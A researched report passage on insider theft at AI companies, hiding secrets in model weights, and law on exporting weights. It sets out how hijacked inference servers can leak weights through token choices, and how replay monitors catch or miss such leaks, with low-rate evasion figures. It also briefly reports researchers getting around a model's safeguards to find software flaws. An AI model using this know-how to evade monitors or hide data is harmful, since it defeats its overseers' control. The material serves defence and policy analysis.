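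A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

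On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

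### xAI's source code

Xuechen Li was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He had just sold about $7 million of company stock and accepted a job at OpenAI, and he resigned on 28 July. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base". The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets, but its account of the facts does not allege that Li took any.

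Li allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. The upload itself was visible, so this was an attempt to cover his tracks rather than steganography. xAI found it on 11 August, 17 days after the upload and ten days after Li had left, in a routine review of logs from software that monitors data leaving the company. xAI says he admitted the theft in writing with his lawyer present, and had changed the password to the most important account on the day the company confronted him.

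In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary restraining order. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination and barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were gone. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Li's lawyer raised the possibility of a criminal case at the hearing, but no charge or final judgment against Li is publicly known.

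xAI also sued OpenAI, and named a second former engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who allegedly copied source code to a personal device before moving there. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026, with permission to try again. In a passage quoted by the Daily Journal, she wrote that the two engineers had moved source code to their own devices but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told or encouraged them to. She was ruling on xAI's allegations, before any trial of the facts. In June she dismissed the revised suit for good, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes.

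### A recorder in a meeting room

In the newest case, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, in October 2026. He is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors say he hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The allegations have not yet been tested in court, and his trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

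In all of these cases the secrets were documents, code or conversations, and no one is accused of taking a model's weights. The distinction matters because weights are much larger than everything else an AI company wants to protect.

### Which secrets would fit inside a released model

Suppose a company releases a model with 100 billion weights in BF16. The file takes 200 GB, and hiding one bit in every weight would store 12.5 GB of data. The table compares this capacity with the sizes of four kinds of secret, using round numbers for illustration.

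| Secret | Size | Hidden bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe (a ten-page document) | 30 KB | 1 in every 400,000 weights |
| Source code (about five million lines, compressed) | 50 MB | 1 in every 250 weights |
| A curated dataset | 10 GB | 4 in every 5 weights |
| A frontier model's weights | 1 TB | 80 in each weight, which has only 16 bits |

A sender could store a thousand copies of the recipe, to protect it against damage, in less space than one copy of the source code. About 550 copies of the recipe would fit into the ordering of gpt-oss-120b's units.

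Source code would probably fit too. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, puts the code for a frontier model at millions of lines. The 14,000 pages in the Ding allegation would hold a similar amount of text. At 3,000 characters a page, they would come to about 42 MB, or roughly 10 MB compressed, though chip diagrams would add to that.

The dataset is a borderline case because hiding it would mean altering most of the weights, and nobody has published a test of a 16-bit language model with that much hidden data. A 4-bit release would leave even less room.

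The frontier model does not fit, because it is five times the size of the carrier. Even a larger carrier, Kimi K3, would hold only 350 GB at one bit per weight, about a third of the stolen model. A thief could split the stolen weights across several releases, but would need to be involved in all of them.

### Weights that leave through a model's answers

A company that keeps its model's weights secret still has to send the model's answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers an attacker who has taken over a server that runs the model. Somebody would notice the traffic if the attacker sent the weights openly. But a language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token (a word or part of one), and the server can encode stolen data in its choices. The answers look ordinary to customers, and an accomplice who asks the right questions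 can collect the data from the answers.

The owner can't close this channel, because the server exists to answer customers. Simple filters that search for long strings of numbers or strange wording catch only clumsy attempts. The 2025 paper uses the fact that an honest server picks tokens by a fixed procedure, with random choices generated from a number called a seed. If the owner knows the seed, a second, trusted machine can replay the same question and work out which token an honest server would have sent. Replaying takes less computation than answering, because the trusted machine already has the full text and can process it all at once.

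The replay check works only if the attacker has not also taken over the trusted machine. It also assumes that the model is not itself built to give away its weights, since a replay would then produce the same leak. Replays are never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Even an honest server therefore sometimes picks a different token from the replay, and a patient attacker can hide data among these mismatches.

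The researchers tested models of 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a version of Qwen3, they limited the attacker to less than 0.5% of the information the traffic could otherwise carry, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, a server sends 1,000 GB of traffic a day, so an attacker who could fill all of it with stolen data would take a 1 TB model in one day. At 0.5%, the attacker gets 5 GB a day and needs 200 days, by which time the owner may have caught the attacker or replaced the model.

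That one-day starting point is a worst case, since no attacker could disguise 1,000 GB of raw weights as conversation. The false-alarm rate is also unclear: the abstract gives it as below 1% and the introduction as 0.01%. If the rate is per token, even 0.01% would mean flagging about 3% of innocent 300-token answers, too many for a service that answers millions of questions a day to investigate.

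### The October 2026 follow-up

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a running score instead of raising an alarm at a single suspicious token, because between 41% and 87% of innocent responses contained at least one mismatch on the four models tested. The score rises when responses with hard-to-explain mismatches arrive more often than in normal traffic, and falls otherwise. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that innocent traffic ever sets off the alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

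The researchers compared two attackers. One does not know the seed, so it cannot tell which token the trusted machine expects. The monitor caught this attacker in all 1,000 trials on every model, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and never raised a false alarm. These trials are slightly weaker evidence than 1,000 independent ones, because the researchers built them by resampling a small collection of responses. When they turned the 2025 classifier into an alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token, it missed this attacker completely and went off in every innocent trial. The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine results over time, so this shows that the classifier needs a rule for doing so. It does not refute the 200-fold estimate.

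An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught an attacker sending 0.026 bits per token, and did so within 250 responses. On OLMoE it caught an attacker sending 0.046 bits per token in fewer than 2% of trials, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught one sending 0.030. Both OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixtures of experts, a design that many large models share. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that this design makes innocent mismatches more common, but four models are too few to tell.

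Most of the defender's gain comes from these very low rates. At about four bytes of text per token, 1,000 GB of traffic a day is 250 billion tokens. An attacker sending 0.046 bits in each would need nearly two years to steal 1 TB, even if the monitor never caught up.

Small secrets get much less protection. On OLMoE, 250 responses at that rate carry under 500 bytes, which is enough for a password or an encryption key. A 30 KB training recipe would take about 16,000 responses, 65 times as many as the trials covered. The experiments don't show whether the monitor would catch the attacker before then, and a service of this size sends 16,000 responses in a couple of seconds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent the theft of small secrets, though it may slow the theft of a whole model enough to matter.

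The monitor estimates what is normal from 250 trusted responses, so its guarantee against false alarms also depends on the model, the software and the customers' questions staying much the same. An operator has to recalibrate it after updating the software or when customers start asking different kinds of question.

### Distillation

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale.

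Distillation needs only the access that customers have. The resulting imitation may be weaker than the original, but the copier doesn't have to move a terabyte out of a guarded data centre. Replaying answers on a trusted machine would not detect distillation, because the server is working as intended, so the owner has to look for suspicious customers instead.

### RAND's security levels

Discussions of how well a company protects its weights usually use a framework from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The framework has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarises them as follows.

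| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most of those powers' top-priority operations |

Insiders appear at SL3, the middle of the scale, so SL3 is the level that would stop someone like Ding. The summary also groups very different people together, though copying files to a personal account takes far less skill than altering a model before release.

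The security levels are ranked by the attackers a system can withstand, not by the routes those attackers use, so the definitions do not specify whether a system must guard against hidden channels. An SL5 system would have to, since a leading intelligence service could presumably use one, but the definition does not spell out what that requires. The framework also concerns the theft of weights. An employee who hides a customer list in weights that the company chose to publish has not stolen any weights, so a company could reach a high level and still miss this kind of leak.

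The 2025 researchers present their method as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5, because it lengthens a covert theft from hours to months or years. That is a sensible reading of SL4 for whole models, but an attacker limited to 5 GB a day could still take 50 MB of source code in 15 minutes.

### Do hidden channels matter yet?

The cases make hidden channels look like a minor concern, because an insider who can upload files unnoticed has no reason to learn steganography. Ding uploaded documents to a personal account for almost a year. Li allegedly did much the same in 2025 and left the company before anyone noticed, even though it had software to detect such uploads.

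Hiding data in a model's weights has the clearest advantage for secrets of intermediate size, such as source code and customer records, which are too large to remember but small enough to fit in a released model. An engineer can remember a training recipe, or most of one, and take it to the next job. In California, according to Beck Reed Riden, the former employer can't win a case merely by arguing that the engineer will inevitably use the recipe in the new job. A frontier model is too big to hide in a release, so a thief would do better to copy the file or, if an imitation is enough, to distil the model.

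Hiding secrets in a model's weights also requires an insider who can alter the model before its release. If the company doesn't publish weights, that person has no released model to hide the secrets in.

The opposing argument is that tighter security changes how insiders steal. The logs exposed Li even though he had allegedly renamed files and deleted records. If a company blocks uploads to personal accounts and checks logs daily, a careful thief will look for outgoing traffic that the company expects and can't block, such as model releases and models' answers.

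Court cases are also a poor sample, because they include only people who got caught. Someone who hid code in a published model would leave nothing unusual in the upload logs, and the owner might have to infer the theft from a rival's products. A court accepted this kind of inference in a 2019 case about self-driving cars, agreeing that a competitor could not have developed its technology in the ten weeks after a former executive left. Beck Reed Riden doubts that this will work as well for AI companies, because they release new capabilities all the time and their models are too opaque for anyone to trace a stolen file's effect.

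The remedies would be weaker too. Lin ordered Li to surrender the places where he kept xAI's files and to stop using them. A court could not recover the files if they were inside a model that thousands of strangers had downloaded.

The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how hard it still is to take files by ordinary means, and the evidence from 2022 to 2025 indicates that it was easy. Where it is easy, a company gains more from monitoring uploads and limiting access than from searching weights for hidden data. Companies that publish models and already control the other routes out have more reason to worry about hidden data. They can clean every model before release, which doesn't require a reliable detector.

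## Export controls and audit rules for model weights

No export control or AI security law appears to mention data hidden in a model's weights. Governments treat weights as valuable assets that rivals or thieves might obtain. Since January 2025, the United States has introduced, suspended and scrapped a control on them. Such controls still matter for hidden data, because an official who approves a model for export also approves any data hidden in its file.

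### The first control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations list controlled items, and whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security added an export control entry for model weights, numbered 4E091. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 145 days to reach that total. Fine-tuning counted towards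 the total, but collecting and preparing the training data did not.

The bureau used training compute as a stand-in for capability, because models trained with more computing power generally perform better, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It worried about weights in particular because anyone can copy them with ordinary computers. A terrorist group that obtained them once could keep the model's abilities permanently and remove its safeguards more easily than someone who can only send the model questions.

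Every export of these weights needed a licence unless an exception applied. The bureau would normally approve applications for 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and normally refuse those for other countries. Companies based in the allied countries could often receive weights without a licence if they followed set security measures. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips made with US technology, but it put no new limits on foreigners who used a model through its developer's servers.

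### The exemption for published weights

Published weights needed no licence, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. The bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now", because they let small companies build products and independent researchers study safety. It also noted that no open model was then known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

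Two further exemptions followed from this one. A company could fine-tune a published model without bringing it under control if the extra training stayed within a limit, which was at least 2 × 10^25 operations. A closed model was also exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than a closed model would need to match the best published one. For example, if the best published model performed as well as a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal weights weaker than those they could download.

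*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such exemptions made the threshold largely symbolic. That claim is too strong for January 2025, when the bureau believed the best closed models were well ahead of open ones. But the rule would have covered fewer and fewer models if open developers had caught up.

### Withdrawal without removal

The rule never had a practical effect on weights. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, though some later accounts treat the announcement as the repeal.

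### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next attempt concerned two Anthropic products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

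On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. One of the two powers it relied on allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

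In the letter, Commerce also treated remote use of the model as an export, and it controlled the model itself, whereas the 2025 rule had controlled only the weights. Until then, the bureau had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and Mayer Brown lists advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that take this position. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the bureau lacked it.

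Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer and never sees the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a customer can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But the essay notes that a skilled person can also partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States that program as an export. The essay concludes that direct access to weights, however, probably is a release of technology.

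The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it told Anthropic that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, though government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong.

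OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lifting the controls did not settle whether remote use is an export. That question hardly matters for hidden data. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*, the weights of models like these normally stay on servers in the United States, so foreign customers receive no file that could hide data.

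### The position in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that nobody had ever enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the parts removed. The new rule mainly concerns chips. For example, it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

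The control list therefore no longer has an entry for AI model weights. An exporter may still need a licence because of who will receive a model or what they will do with it, and Commerce could send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. But no general rule would have an official examine a weight file before it leaves the country.

### Arguments over open models

The debate over whether to control open models has continued since the removal. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective unless governments could also ban dangerous models that failed them. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would mostly bind law-abiding Americans.

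Events in June gave the objection some support. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the letter to Anthropic and advertised it as available without borders. Z.ai must have built the model well before the letter, so the controls did not cause the release, but they did give Z.ai a selling point. An article in Just Security concludes more broadly that export controls can gain time, and still work for equipment such as chip-making machines, but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

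Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Any such point must come before publication or outside the file. Chips are the obvious candidate, since a company that can't get enough of them can't train a frontier model to publish, and the November rule applies at that point. A government could also regulate the developer's decision to release the weights, but that is legally harder.

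Licensing exports of model weights raises a free speech problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. American courts are suspicious of rules that make people ask the government's permission before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to justify a ban and to get a quick decision from a court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption export rules, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are a harder case because people write and read source code but cannot read a model's weights. A licensing system with the protections Vagle recommends might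 survive whether or not the courts decide that weights are speech.

His argument would also apply to any search for hidden data before publication. An official who could hold back a model until satisfied that it contained no secret message could do so indefinitely, because no test could rule one out. A fixed cleaning step that takes minutes would be much easier to defend in court.

### Duties to protect weights

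Security laws require developers to stop other people from stealing or tampering with their model weights, but don't restrict where developers may send them. Illinois has the newest of these laws, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

| Law | In force | Developers covered | Duty concerning weights |
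|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access |
| California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a plan that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, by insiders or outsiders |
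| EU AI Act | August 2025 for these duties | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |

The wording of two of these laws fits steganography quite well, though none of them was written with it in mind. An employee who overwrites low-order bits of unreleased weights with customer records has made the kind of unauthorised change that a Californian developer's plan must address, and has probably committed "tampering" in Illinois. The European duty is more general, though the Act's introductory text mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and the protection of weights.

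The laws would help only against someone acting without the developer's permission. They would not help against a company that used its own model to smuggle out another firm's secrets, because no one would have gained unauthorised access to the weights. They also cover only the largest developers, but a model well below their thresholds can hold a customer list. A hospital that publishes a small medical model would have to consult privacy law instead.

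Nee also warns of the risk that a regulator will order a company to delete a model. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. The settlement required the company to delete images of customers and any algorithms it had developed from them. A regulator that found patient records hidden in a model might similarly order the company to delete it, but that would not remove copies other people had already downloaded.

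### What a licence cannot cover

No published legal analysis appears to connect hidden payloads with export licensing, so the connection is an inference from the rules and the experiments. The National Security Policy Center (2025), a policy research group, comes closest, arguing that it is "near impossible" to show knowledge of a model's end use from code or changes in its weights. Hidden payloads raise a similar problem about what the recipient of a model is getting.

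Under the 2025 rule, officials would have reviewed the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. An exporter could have described all of these truthfully and still sent a file with a chip design hidden in its low-order bits. The compute threshold would not have helped, because it measures only the computing power used to train the declared model. Officials need data centre records to verify that figure, since two models of the same size can take very different amounts of computing power to train.

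The exemptions would have made it easier to smuggle controlled material inside model weights. Published models needed no licence, so nobody would have reviewed them. Today, nearly all models need no licence and get no review. Hiding controlled material in an exempt model does not make it legal to export, but the exemption removes the review in which an official might have asked about it.

The payload could also be a second model. Its training would count towards the threshold wherever someone stored its weights, so under the 2025 rule a hidden copy of a frontier model would still have needed a licence. Compressing it would probably not have changed that, since the rule treated quantisation of foreign-made weights as further training that left them under control. In each case the law would have applied to the payload, but an official looking at the carrier would have had no reason to suspect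 a payload.

Chips are easier to license in this respect because a laboratory can measure how fast they run. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows the bureau to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China if, among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States verifies their performance. A laboratory can also measure how well a model answers questions, but a model carrying hidden data would pass that test because its builder designed it to keep working.

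### Three replies

A frontier model's weights are too big to hide in an ordinary release, which is one reason to doubt that smuggling matters for the models governments worry about most. A smaller model might fit, but it might not have needed a licence under the 2025 rule. A developer could distil it from a much stronger model, using far fewer than 10^26 operations in its own training. It is unclear whether the rule would also have counted the computation the stronger model used to generate the training examples. The models that are easiest to hide may therefore be ones that a compute threshold would miss even if their owner declared them. Documents are the more likely payload, and chip designs and source code may need a licence in their own right.

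The second reply is that a defender can remove most payloads with little effort and without finding them. A government could make cleaning a condition of a licence, much as the 2025 rule required security measures for some exports and the January 2026 rule required laboratory tests. An independent party would need to clean the file and record the hash of the version that leaves, because an exporter who wanted to hide a payload could run the cleaning tool first and insert the data afterwards.

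Required cleaning would work better against a dishonest employee at an honest company than against a dishonest company. The honest company wants the cleaning to succeed and can give the auditor its records and the original file. A dishonest company can hide information where the required tool won't remove it, such as in answers the model has memorised. Regulators would also have to update the tool for new model designs and accept small changes in the model's answers.

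The third reply is that the law punishes smuggling whether or not an inspector can detect it. Under US law, a person who wilfully breaks export rules can face up to 20 years in prison. The regulations generally don't treat sending encrypted technology as an export if the sender meets certain conditions, such as not deliberately storing it in countries like China. But someone who hands over the key, knowing that this will release the technology, needs the same permission as for the technology itself. An employee who hid a controlled design in a public model would therefore probably break the law by sending the key to an accomplice abroad, if not earlier.

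Liability of this kind is useful because a case can start with evidence outside the weights, such as a key in a message, the hiding program on a laptop or an accomplice who decides to talk. Civil penalties for export violations don't require proof of intent, so a company could in principle face one for a payload that an employee hid, which would give it a reason to clean models before release. But a law deters a careful insider much less if the only evidence is in a file that nobody can read.

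### What an auditor can attest

An auditor cannot certify that a weight file is free of hidden data, but can make narrower statements about it. The table lists four, with the evidence for each and what that evidence would miss.

| What the auditor can state | Evidence | What could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| The released file is the one the developer submitted | Matching cryptographic hashes | Anything already in the submitted file |
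| The file matches a trusted reference | An exact comparison, after repeating any conversion | Anything already in the reference |
| The developer trained the model as its records describe | Code, data, chip use and saved checkpoints from the training run | Changes that nobody recorded, or that malicious training code made |
| A particular tool cleaned the file before release | Hashes of the file before and after, and a second run of the tool | Data in places the tool doesn't alter |

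The training records are the hardest to check. An auditor can compare the claimed amount of computation with the number of chips and the hours they ran. With 20,000 chips at the speed in the earlier example, a claim of 5 × 10^25 operations implies about 72 days. If the logs show 145 days of use, the developer would need to explain the extra time. An auditor can also restart training from one saved checkpoint and check whether it reproduces the next one. Because of rounding, the two results may match only approximately, and a payload in the lowest bits could fit within the difference.

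Auditors can make their most useful statement about weights that have been cleaned, because they don't have to judge whether the weights held hidden data. If the tool overwrote the last eight bits of every weight, the auditor can say that no earlier data survives in those bits. The statement should name the tool, its settings and the parts of the model it covered. If the certificate only used the word "sanitised", buyers would assume more than the auditor knows.

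Certifying that no payload exists would require ruling out every method of hiding data, including unpublished ones. The available detectors can't do that even for the known methods. Even a clean model's bits can be turned into a stolen document. Anyone can compare a million of the model's low-order bits with a document of the same length and construct a million-bit key that converts one into the other. A long enough key can do this for any file and any document, so whether a file holds a payload depends partly on what somebody did to it, which can't be determined from the file alone.

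An investigator who obtains the key to a hidden payload can prove that the payload exists, even though inspecting the weights alone would have given no grounds for suspicion. If a 256-bit key turns a model's low-order bits into a readable million-bit document, chance is not a plausible explanation, because the key is too short to contain the document.
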